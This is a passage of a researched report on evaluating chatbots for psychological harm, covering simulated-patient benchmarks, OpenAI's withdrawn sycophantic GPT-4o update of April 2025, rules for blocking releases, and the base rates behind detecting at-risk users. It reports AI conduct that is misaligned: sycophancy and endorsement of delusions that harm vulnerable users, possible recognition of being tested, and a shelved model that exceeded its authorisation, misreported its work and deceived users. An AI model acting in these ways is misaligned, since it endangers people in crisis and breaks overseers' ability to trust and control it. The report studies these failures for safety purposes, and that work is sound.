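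SIM-VAIL comes closer than the other main tests to revealing new harms in advance. Three psychiatrists wrote the profiles from clinical knowledge of what sustains each illness, and they could have written much the same profiles before anybody reported a death. Automating the test required models from 2025 to play the patients, but clinicians could have played them to test earlier chatbots, at greater cost. The test can find only the dangers its 30 profiles cover, and its conversations last only ten turns, while those in the reported cases went on for weeks.

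### Scenarios built from reported cases

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. Some of these cases rest on families' allegations in lawsuits, and the researchers did not independently establish that the chatbot caused the outcome.

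The researchers used GPT-5 to summarise what the chatbot had done in each of the 18 cases and what had followed. GPT-5 then wrote five versions of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, producing 2,160 scenarios. It also wrote the user's messages in advance, following recognised clinical stages from the first signs of trouble to an acute crisis. The researchers sent these messages to four models, and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, labelled each reply as improving the situation, worsening it or making no difference.

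About 37% of the labelled replies made the situation worse and 53% improved it. GPT-5 did best, with 87% of its replies judged helpful, and Euryale, a model popular for role-playing, did worst, with 26%. Excluding neutral replies, more than half of the replies in the homicide and addiction scenarios made the situation worse, compared with 34% for suicide and 23% for depression. The models seem to have learned to respond better to crises that people name openly.

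In one scenario, a 16-year-old girl believes that a software update has killed a sentient being inside her chatbot. When her father tries to take her phone, she shoves him, and he hits a table and goes quiet. Google's Gemma praised her for setting a boundary, and Meta's Llama replied only that it could not help. GPT-5 asked whether he was breathing and told her to call the emergency services. In another, a user putting their affairs in order, which can be a warning sign of suicide, mentions organising documents for a niece. Gemma called this practical and brave. The reply is kind and would seem harmless without the rest of the conversation.

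GPT-5 improved as the crisis deepened, from 76% helpful replies at the earliest stage to 93% at the fourth. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that replies grew worse over time. The designs probably explain the difference. In the scenarios from reported cases, the user's messages are written in advance and become more alarming whatever the chatbot replies, so the danger gets easier to recognise. In SIM-VAIL, the simulated user reacts to each reply and can build on anything the chatbot has already conceded. A delusional spiral requires that kind of reaction, so prewritten messages cannot produce one.

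The grading has a related weakness. GPT-5-mini graded replies using a description of the scenario, including its expected outcome, but without the earlier conversation. It could therefore judge a reply by an outcome no chatbot can know in advance, but it could not detect that the chatbot had given the same empty reassurance nine times. GPT-5's score may also have been inflated, because GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and a closely related model graded its replies. In a separate check, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models graded their own replies more leniently than other models did.

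This method mostly reconstructs known harms. Changing the user's age, gender and income made little difference compared with changing the model or the type of harm, so the 2,160 scenarios are largely variations on 18 stories. One exception was that elderly users had about 24% lower odds of a helpful reply than other adults. A developer preparing a model in late 2025 could have used these scenarios, but the makers of the first popular chatbots had no such cases to work from.

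### Does the conversation become more delusional?

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) measured how language changes over a conversation. They collected posts from 1,166 Reddit users who wrote often in forums about paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality, and matched them with people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. They gave GPT-5-nano five of each person's posts as examples and had it imitate that person in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two small open models. Some of the comparison conversations came from public collections of real chats instead.

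A separate program scored the language from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled the posts about unreality and paranoia. With GPT-5, the imitations of people from those forums had an average score of 0.75, and their scores rose by about 0.02 a turn. The comparison group averaged 0.37, and its scores fell slightly. Results were similar with the two small models.

Conversations involving doubts about reality showed the fastest or joint-fastest rise with every model. The chatbots often replied to these doubts with remarks like "some philosophers have proposed simulation theories", which is true and would be a reasonable answer to a student. Eugene Torres, the Manhattan accountant, began with a conversation about simulation theory.

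The rising score may not reflect worsening delusions. The program learned to distinguish one set of forums from another, so it may partly be measuring the topic, as Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge. Several of the forums were about depersonalisation, a feeling of being unreal that people usually recognise as a symptom. The study also compares two kinds of user rather than the same user with and without a chatbot. GPT-5-nano could also have caused some of the rise by exaggerating the traits in its five examples as the conversation went on.

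A further experiment answers part of this objection. The researchers told the chatbot the user's latest score at every turn, and it became more cautious. The scores then fell by about as much per turn as they had risen before, so the chatbot's replies influence where these simulated conversations go. A real person with delusions would probably be harder to steer, because delusions resist evidence and the simulated user, GPT-5-nano, doesn't have any.

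The Reddit posts were all public by April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Reports of AI-related psychosis prompted the study, so it reconstructs a known harm, but a developer who had thought of the danger could have used the posts to simulate such users without waiting for the first case.

### Replaying real delusional spirals

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their use of chatbots. The full collection contains 391,562 messages, and about nine in ten of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o. The researchers selected 589 passages, each of up to 20 messages, in which the chatbot showed one of 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, declaring love for the user and discouraging self-harm. They removed names and other identifying details.

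As in OpenAI's replay method, the model under test writes the next reply in a real conversation. GPT-5.1 then judges whether the reply shows a given harmful behaviour. The table gives the share of replies that show behaviours from each of four harmful groups, for the original transcripts and two of the models tested.

| Behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
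| Delusional | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| Sycophantic | 62% | 36% | About 21% |
| Romantic or otherwise relational | 67% | 36% | 11% |
| Facilitating harm | 12% | 7% | Less than 1% |

GPT-4o did much better when retested than in the original transcripts, most of which contained its own responses. Moore and colleagues expected this because they had picked the points where it had responded worst. If someone rolls a hundred dice and rerolls only the sixes, most will not come up six again. The live version of ChatGPT may also have behaved worse because it had hidden instructions and memories of earlier chats, which the test leaves out. The original transcripts are therefore a poor baseline, and comparing the models with each other is fairer.

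GPT-5.4's results suggest substantial progress, but newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50% of the time, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4 Turbo, although the test may be biased against GPT-4o because so many of the passages record its own failures. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviour 27% of the time, compared with 14% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64% of the time.

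The study also provides the most direct evidence for OpenAI's claim that safeguards weaken in long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. A model might be copying bad replies from the longer history, so the researchers adjusted for the number of bad replies. After that adjustment, every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the rate of relational replies by about six, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four.

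DelusionEval is designed to reconstruct known harms and check whether a new model would repeat them. As in OpenAI's replay, a different model wrote the earlier replies, and with a better model the conversation might never have reached that point. Eighteen people also cannot represent everyone at risk. But OpenAI would have had access to most of these conversations long before the researchers did, so it could have built a similar test earlier, where its users' privacy choices allowed.

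### What developers publish

Developers report some of their own tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI announced tests of emotional reliance and mental health emergencies in October 2025, two months after it released GPT-5. When it released GPT-5.1 that November, OpenAI described its tests as typically very long conversations whose earlier turns contain undesired behaviour by past models. It has since added tests in which simulated users react to the chatbot and try to provoke a failure.

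Its August 2026 report gives these shares of acceptable replies in the tests with simulated users:

| Subject | Previous default model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion and other mental health emergencies | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Only the decline on self-harm was statistically significant. The figures are for single replies, so they look better than figures for whole conversations would. If 1.9% of replies on mental health were unacceptable and the failures were independent, 32% of conversations with 20 replies would include at least one failure. For self-harm, it would be 88%. Failures probably cluster in conversations that have already gone wrong, which would lower both percentages, but a reader cannot work out by how much. OpenAI also tests the model without the safeguards that ChatGPT adds.

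The same report includes separate tests for users under 18. The share of acceptable replies about eating disorders rose from 64% to 81%, but OpenAI says the differences across these tests are not statistically significant, which suggests that some of the test sets are small.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. This is close to the situation that tests using single questions miss. OpenAI reported significant gains over earlier models. In tests with simulated users, the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna scored about the same as their predecessors. OpenAI's report on the October update to those models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers another test, MentalHealthBench.

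Google has published less on these subjects. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported safety mainly as a change from the previous model in broad categories such as text and image requests, and gave no separate figures for self-harm, delusion or emotional reliance. Anthropic publishes figures on suicide and self-harm, but its scenarios and standards differ from OpenAI's, so readers can't tell from their reports which company's chatbot is safer. Tests by outside researchers are better for comparing chatbots because they use the same users and grader for every model.

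### Whether simulated users resemble patients

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors in Britain and the United States to rate exchanges from the study's conversations. The doctors gave the simulated users an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% of them clearly artificial. They judged whether a real person might plausibly write such a message, which is a less demanding test than whether patients usually do. Ten of the doctors stated a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist.

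In a different test, the Reddit imitations matched the vocabulary and style of the person they imitated better than those of another person from the same group. This shows that GPT-5-nano can copy how someone writes, but a person's illness also affects what they do next. They may stop sleeping, lose a job, stop taking medication, or return to the chat at four in the morning having forgotten what they agreed to. A simulated user does these things only if its instructions include them, and its conversation usually runs without a break.

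Real transcripts avoid this problem. Moore and colleagues describe theirs as all quite unique, shaped by each person's circumstances, and doubt that simulations could easily produce such conversations. But they warn that removing names may have left clues that could let a model recognise the test. The software they used sometimes inserted full names with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat.

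Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was being audited. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A simulated user who is trying to provoke a failure will probably find more failures than an ordinary patient would, but a ten-turn limit will miss those that take weeks to develop. Weilnhammer and colleagues say their results reveal a "risk floor", meaning that real conversations contain dangers they did not test. That is a reasonable claim about the kinds of harm, but it would be a mistake to treat 64% as the minimum failure rate among real patients.

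### Whether clinicians agree on a good reply

Every score depends on someone's idea of a good reply, and clinicians often disagree. When two doctors in the SIM-VAIL study rated the same exchange for safety, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between a doctor and the automated grader was 0.49. The researchers correctly conclude that the grader was at least as reliable as another clinician, but the clinicians' ratings were not very reliable themselves.

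Agreement was better for whole conversations. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the study scored 270 of them, and his scores agreed well with the grader's (0.73 on a similar scale). The doctors had seen only one exchange at a time, so missing context may explain part of their disagreement. The psychiatrist had also helped to write the profiles, which makes him more likely than an outsider to share the grader's standards.

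OpenAI's experts also disagreed fairly often. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that there is little agreement about what a chatbot should do when someone expresses delusions or thoughts of self-harm. Suggesting a hotline or a break seems better than nothing, but users can easily ignore such suggestions. Some clinicians would want the chatbot to challenge a delusion quickly, while others would fear driving the person to a chatbot that agrees with them.

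The choice of grader can also change how large an improvement appears. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that experts found 39% fewer undesired replies from its updated model than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. The automated scores mentioned earlier imply an 89% reduction compared with the August version of GPT-5. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they compare the updated model with different older models.

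Disagreement between raters matters less for comparing models than for judging individual replies. Random differences in ratings largely cancel out over hundreds of conversations, so they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. But a larger test does not correct mistakes that most graders share, as would happen if most of them regarded warmth as a sign of safety.

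### Whether a bad score predicts harm

None of the four studies compared its scores with what happened to users afterwards. In the title of the SIM-VAIL paper, "clinically validated" means that doctors' ratings of the text agreed to some extent with the grader's. Moore and colleagues warn that a high score on their test is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

A test score can predict harm only if the model behaves in real use roughly as it does in the test, and if that behaviour affects people's health. The little evidence about behaviour is mixed. OpenAI's tests with simulated users indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse on self-harm, but a trial on real traffic did not. There is even less evidence about health. DelusionEval's transcripts come only from people who reported harm. Many others may have received equally sycophantic replies and stayed well, and without their transcripts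 researchers cannot tell which of the 16 behaviours raises the risk, or by how much.

Counting reported cases for each chatbot would not show which is safer. Grok 4 had the worst scores in SIM-VAIL, while most of the lawsuits described earlier concern ChatGPT. ChatGPT has so many users that it would probably appear in more cases even if it were safer. A useful comparison would need the number of at-risk users of each chatbot and how long they spent using it, which the companies do not publish.

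A developer can act on a test even if it has never been shown to predict deaths. A reply that congratulates a girl for injuring her father is a failure in itself, and a company has reason to fix it before release. Evidence that a test predicts harm matters more for subtler behaviours. Warmth, for example, might make a lonely user dependent or might keep a suicidal user talking until help arrives, so penalising it in every case could make the product more dangerous.

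### What supervised studies could do

No ethics committee should approve the most obvious experiment, which would randomly assign people with psychosis to a sycophantic or a cautious chatbot and see who gets worse. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, requires researchers to minimise risks and, if the risks prove to outweigh the benefits, to consider whether to continue, change or immediately stop the study. A person in an acute crisis may also be unable to give informed consent. A researcher who sees a participant planning suicide has to step in, which ends the conversation the study was meant to observe. Weilnhammer et al. and Shimgekar et al. both give the danger to real people as a reason for using simulations.

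Much safer studies could answer some of the open questions. Researchers could ask patients for permission to read their past conversations, then compare people who became ill with similar people who used chatbots just as much but stayed well. This would be the quickest way to learn which behaviours matter. Reverse causation could still distort the results, because a person who is already becoming ill writes different messages and so receives different replies. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing people whose early messages were similar.

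Patients who have recovered could check simulated users against their own transcripts and point out where the simulations give in too easily or explain themselves too well. Clinicians could also try to tell real conversations from simulated ones. If they succeeded most of the time, the designers could learn from their explanations what to change.

Experiments on healthy volunteers can test the effects of flattery directly. In a 2026 *Science* paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, participants discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who received the flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment could not produce a delusion, because the beliefs at stake were ordinary and the conversations were short.

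A trial with patients could be acceptable if every participant received something at least as safe as the product they already used. Researchers could randomly assign stable outpatients who already talk to a chatbot to keep the usual version or switch to one with stronger safeguards, while clinicians watched the conversations and could stop them. Researchers supervised participants similarly in the Dartmouth trial of Therabot. Supervision would make the worst outcomes rarer and harder to study, but researchers could measure sleep, contact with other people and how firmly patients held a false belief. If these outcomes worsened in 10% of patients with the usual version and 5% with the safer one, a trial with about 430 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

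## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a warning before release

A test can prevent harm only if the developer is willing to delay a release because of the result. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, although some of its own testers thought something was wrong with the new version. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published two accounts of the episode, and *The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about this and other decisions, so outsiders know an unusual amount about how OpenAI chose to go ahead.

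### How the update became more sycophantic

During post-training, OpenAI scores each reply on several measures, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and combines the scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

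An invented example shows how modest changes can have a sudden effect. Suppose an honest reply gets 8 points on the main score and 5 from users' clicks, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

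### What the tests and the testers found

The update mostly did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, which covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include that work.

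The company also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to small groups of users and compares their reactions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the *Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the test included a handful of candidates. According to four employees, users preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

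OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check on the model's training because both relied partly on users' clicks. If people like flattery, a more flattering model does better in both, and picking the most popular of several candidates strengthens the effect. People in crisis would have been too few to change the averages, and they may have liked the flattering version best.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to the company, testers were more concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

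The *Times* account suggests a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had seemed off to the team because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The article mentions the channel before it describes the release, but gives no date for it. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy among themselves but left the word out of their formal findings. The Slack messages would be better evidence than either account, because OpenAI and its employees described the warning after they knew how the update had turned out.

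The test results for the update, HH, were good, but its testers' impressions were not, and OpenAI had to decide which to follow. It released HH because the users who had tried the update liked it. A week later, OpenAI described that decision as "the wrong call".

### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. Other replies were more dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT encouraged a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive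 actions.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. HH was therefore in general use for about four days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the percentages OpenAI estimated in October applied to that audience, about 350,000 people would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and 750,000 would show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many of these people got a harmful reply from HH.

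The withdrawal did not solve the problem, because the previous version, which dated from late March and which employees called GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further.

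The dates limit which harms the April update could have caused. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the release. Eugene Torres, the accountant, had his conversations about simulated reality in May, after the withdrawal. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, but it did not link these crises to the update. The update is therefore much better evidence of how OpenAI made decisions than of what caused the deaths.

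### The separate dispute over May 2024

Many of the lawsuits focus on a different decision, the original release of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI brought the date forward to beat an announcement by Google and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. *The Washington Post* had reported in July 2024 that some employees complained of a rushed, one-week test. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

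Even if the allegation is true, more time might not have revealed the danger to at-risk users. The tests in the *Post*'s report were about catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and running them for longer would probably not have detected flattery. OpenAI still had no sycophancy test in its release process almost a year later. The complaint about 2024 is that the company spent too little time testing, whereas in April 2025 it had finished its usual checks and its staff had noticed something that had not shown up in the measurements.

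### Unforeseeable, unmeasured or outweighed

Some facts support the view that OpenAI could not have foreseen what HH would do. Each change had looked harmless on its own, and the test results and trial users' reactions were good. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. It is therefore plausible that the company did not expect such a large change.

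But sycophancy was already a known problem. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already prohibited it, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI in 2020, told the *Times* that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". When she tested the company's model that year with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

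OpenAI's own explanation suggests that the problem was foreseeable but unmeasured. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but had no release test for it. The *Times* reports that employees were already working on one. A small test could have been enough. If, for example, the old model endorsed a bad idea in 10% of leading questions and the new one in 20%, putting about 200 questions to each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a test can work even though deaths and psychiatric crises are rare, because it measures the flattery that may contribute to them, which was common enough for users to notice over a weekend.

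There is also good evidence that OpenAI noticed the problem and gave more weight to user approval. The company wrote that it had considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions but released it because of positive signals from users. The employees who spoke to the *Times* described the decision in much the same way. However, the testers objected to HH's manner, and neither account mentions anyone warning before the release that it might feed a psychosis or encourage a suicide. The public evidence shows that OpenAI released the update knowing it had a flaw, but not that it knew the flaw could endanger lives.

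The best explanation is probably that staff noticed the flattery, but the company had no measure of how serious it was, and the measures it did have favoured release. The company was unaware of the severity partly because of its earlier choices about what to measure. At the time, its investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

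### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases over such problems based on testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce even subtle updates.

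Outsiders can verify that OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, because its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 gave the results. The new default model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. Outsiders can less easily tell whether OpenAI now gives unfavourable impressions or test results more weight than users' reactions. In August 2026 it made GPT-5.6 Sol a default model despite the model's worse results in simulated conversations about self-harm. That decision was still better informed than the one in April 2025, because the company's trial on real traffic measured bad replies as well as what users liked.

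The commercial pressure also continued. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and within days of its release OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to four employees. He told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

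### The release that OpenAI stopped in 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users. The model also showed more deception than earlier models.

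Stopping the release had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came a day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it, because rivals have strong incentives to release anyway.

The main difference from April 2025 is that OpenAI had a relevant measure this time. Its safety overview for the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, had introduced a suite of alignment evaluations and reported, among other qualities, whether the model stayed within its authorised task. A lower score on such a test is easier to defend in a meeting than a feeling that something is off. OpenAI was also under much more outside pressure. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry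 faces pressure* (2026), the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release after bad test results, but not that testers' unease alone would be enough, or that the company would do the same for a model that was popular but too flattering. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra mainly concerned software agents exceeding their instructions, which can embarrass a business customer immediately, whereas someone whom ChatGPT is flattering may have no complaint.

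### What rule would have delayed the update

OpenAI promised to act on testers' impressions but did not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly. The simplest rule would delay an update whenever experienced testers report that something feels wrong. That rule would have stopped the April update, but it would also stop harmless ones, because professional testers will often dislike something about a new personality. OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to versions that turned out to be fine. Even if it had, the rate would be unreliable, because OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025.

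An invented example shows why that number matters. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates are harmful and testers object to 4 of those 5. The table shows how many harmless updates the rule would delay, depending on how critical testers are. The last column gives the point at which the rule's benefit equals the harm done by delays, assuming every delay does the same harm and always reveals any problem.

| Harmless updates that testers object to | Harmful updates delayed | Harmless updates delayed | The rule is worthwhile if a harmful release costs at least |
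|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | About 5 | 2 times as much as a delay |
| 20% | 4 | 19 | 6 times as much as a delay |
| 50% | 4 | About 48 | 13 times as much as a delay |

Even in the last row, where more than nine in ten delays are unnecessary, the rule is easy to justify if a delay lasts a week and a harmful release reaches hundreds of thousands of people in crisis. It is much harder to justify if each objection stops an update for good, since users would also go without any safety improvements it contained.

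A less disruptive rule would let an objection trigger a test. The testers would have to describe the fault, and the company would have a week to write a few hundred questions that measure it. "Felt slightly off" is too vague, but "validates the user with over-the-top language", roughly the complaint in the *Times* account, is specific enough. Most harmless updates would then go out a week late. The rule depends on testers noticing the fault, and staff who use a model for a few days may miss one that takes weeks to affect a lonely or manic user.

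The company would also need a fixed limit on sycophancy. If each version only has to be about as good as the last, HH would only have had to match GG, which was already too flattering. Five updates that each raised the rate of sycophantic replies by a tenth would together raise it by 61%. A test with 200 questions would probably miss every one of those increases, since detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes about 15,000 questions for each model.

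Another option is to require developers to show that an update is safe before releasing it, whether or not anybody objects. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues for a similar rule in training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that adjusts a model towards higher-scoring replies. A strict rule for releases would block almost every update, because some possible test is always missing. A narrower rule would require a test only for each fault that the company's own principles prohibit. The Model Spec had listed sycophancy as a fault to avoid since February 2025, so this rule would have delayed GG in March as well as HH in April, without relying on anyone's impressions. The delay would have lasted until OpenAI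 had a working sycophancy test, which it could then have used on every later update.

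## Preventing harm while a conversation is under way

Even a developer that tests carefully and holds back bad updates will release models that sometimes fail, so some protection has to work during the conversation. The developer can change how the model replies to everyone, for example by training it not to agree with delusions or help with self-harm. The developer can also try to detect which users are at risk and have the model respond to them differently.

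Developers can change the model for everyone without knowing who is in danger. When a chatbot declines to confirm that a user's neighbours are spying on him, he may gain a lot if he is becoming paranoid and loses little if he is thinking clearly. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a study for state legislators, puts reducing extreme harms for all users first among its six principles for legislation.

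### Changing the model for everyone

The best-documented attempt is the update that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI published three kinds of result:

| Subject | Fall in inadequate replies in real use | Acceptable replies on hard tests, August and October versions | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
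|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusion | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of long, difficult conversations, where its safeguards had been weakest.

All the measures improved, which is more convincing than an improvement in only one. The hard tests probably exaggerate the gain, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August version was therefore bound to score low, and almost any different model would have done somewhat better. Performance elsewhere seems to have declined little. On a test of short factual questions, the share of correct answers fell from 46% to 44%.

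These are the company's own figures, and they describe replies rather than what happened to the people who received them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, provides an independent baseline. Its researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers, and in August 2025 it classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT replies as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Repeating the test with the same questions would give an outside check on OpenAI's progress.

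When a developer changes a model for everyone, the change also affects users who were attached to the old version, as the reaction to GPT-5's cooler tone showed. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who had spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT and felt that OpenAI had "lobotomized" her. He knew she was not real, but the loss still distressed him. Making a model safer for most people can therefore hurt some of the lonely users the developer is trying to protect.

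### How often an alarm would be right

Detection has to find a small group among a very large one. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which would be good performance for software that reads ordinary conversation. Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Signs of suicidal planning | No such signs | Total |
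|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms are right, or about 12%. In general, if a share *b* of users show the signs, and the detector catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are right is:

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

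Catching every person who shows the signs would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 13%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 57%, so a developer that wants trustworthy alarms should focus mainly on reducing false alarms.

Judging messages one at a time makes a larger share of alarms false. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the same error rates, about 4% of the alarms for suicidal messages would be correct, and fewer than 1% of those for psychosis or mania.

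False alarms also accumulate. If they were independent from week to week, an ordinary user would have a 41% chance of at least one in a year. In practice, they would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime novelists, nurses and psychology students.

A second check can make alarms much more reliable. If it confirms 90% of the correct alarms and only 10% of the false ones, 1,215 correct and about 1,000 false alarms remain, so 55% are correct. But the two checks together miss 285 people, compared with 150 for the first check alone. The improvement also depends on the checks making different mistakes, and both might wrongly flag a novelist's realistic suicide note.

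A correct alarm shows only that a user has written about suicide. Very few such users will die by suicide, and neither software nor psychiatrists can predict which ones will.

### Which responses tolerate false alarms

The detector in the table raises about 7.4 false alarms for each correct one. Responding to an alarm is worthwhile, on average, only if the benefit to one person at risk exceeds the combined harm to 7.4 people who were never in danger.

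A gentler reply easily passes that test. If ChatGPT answers a novelist with a little too much concern, she loses a few seconds and can explain that she is writing fiction. A helpline number is about as small an interruption, at least the first time. For these responses, the developer can therefore set the detector to catch as many vulnerable users as possible and accept the false alarms.

Calling the police whenever a detector flags a conversation is not justified. Officers would visit the homes of seven people who had said nothing dangerous for each one who had. A more accurate detector would reduce these mistaken visits, but a visit can also frighten or endanger a person who was flagged correctly. The case for calling is stronger when a user threatens to kill someone else, because the potential victim can't protect herself, but a person should read the conversation before anyone calls.

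Closing a user's account is a poor response to suicidal thoughts, even when the system has detected them correctly. It takes away something the person was relying on, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, and may send them to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

Telling a relative falls between these extremes. It may bring help, but it can also reveal a secret to someone the user fears. The user's consent makes a large difference, as does having a person check the message before it goes out.

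### Measuring the chatbot instead of the user

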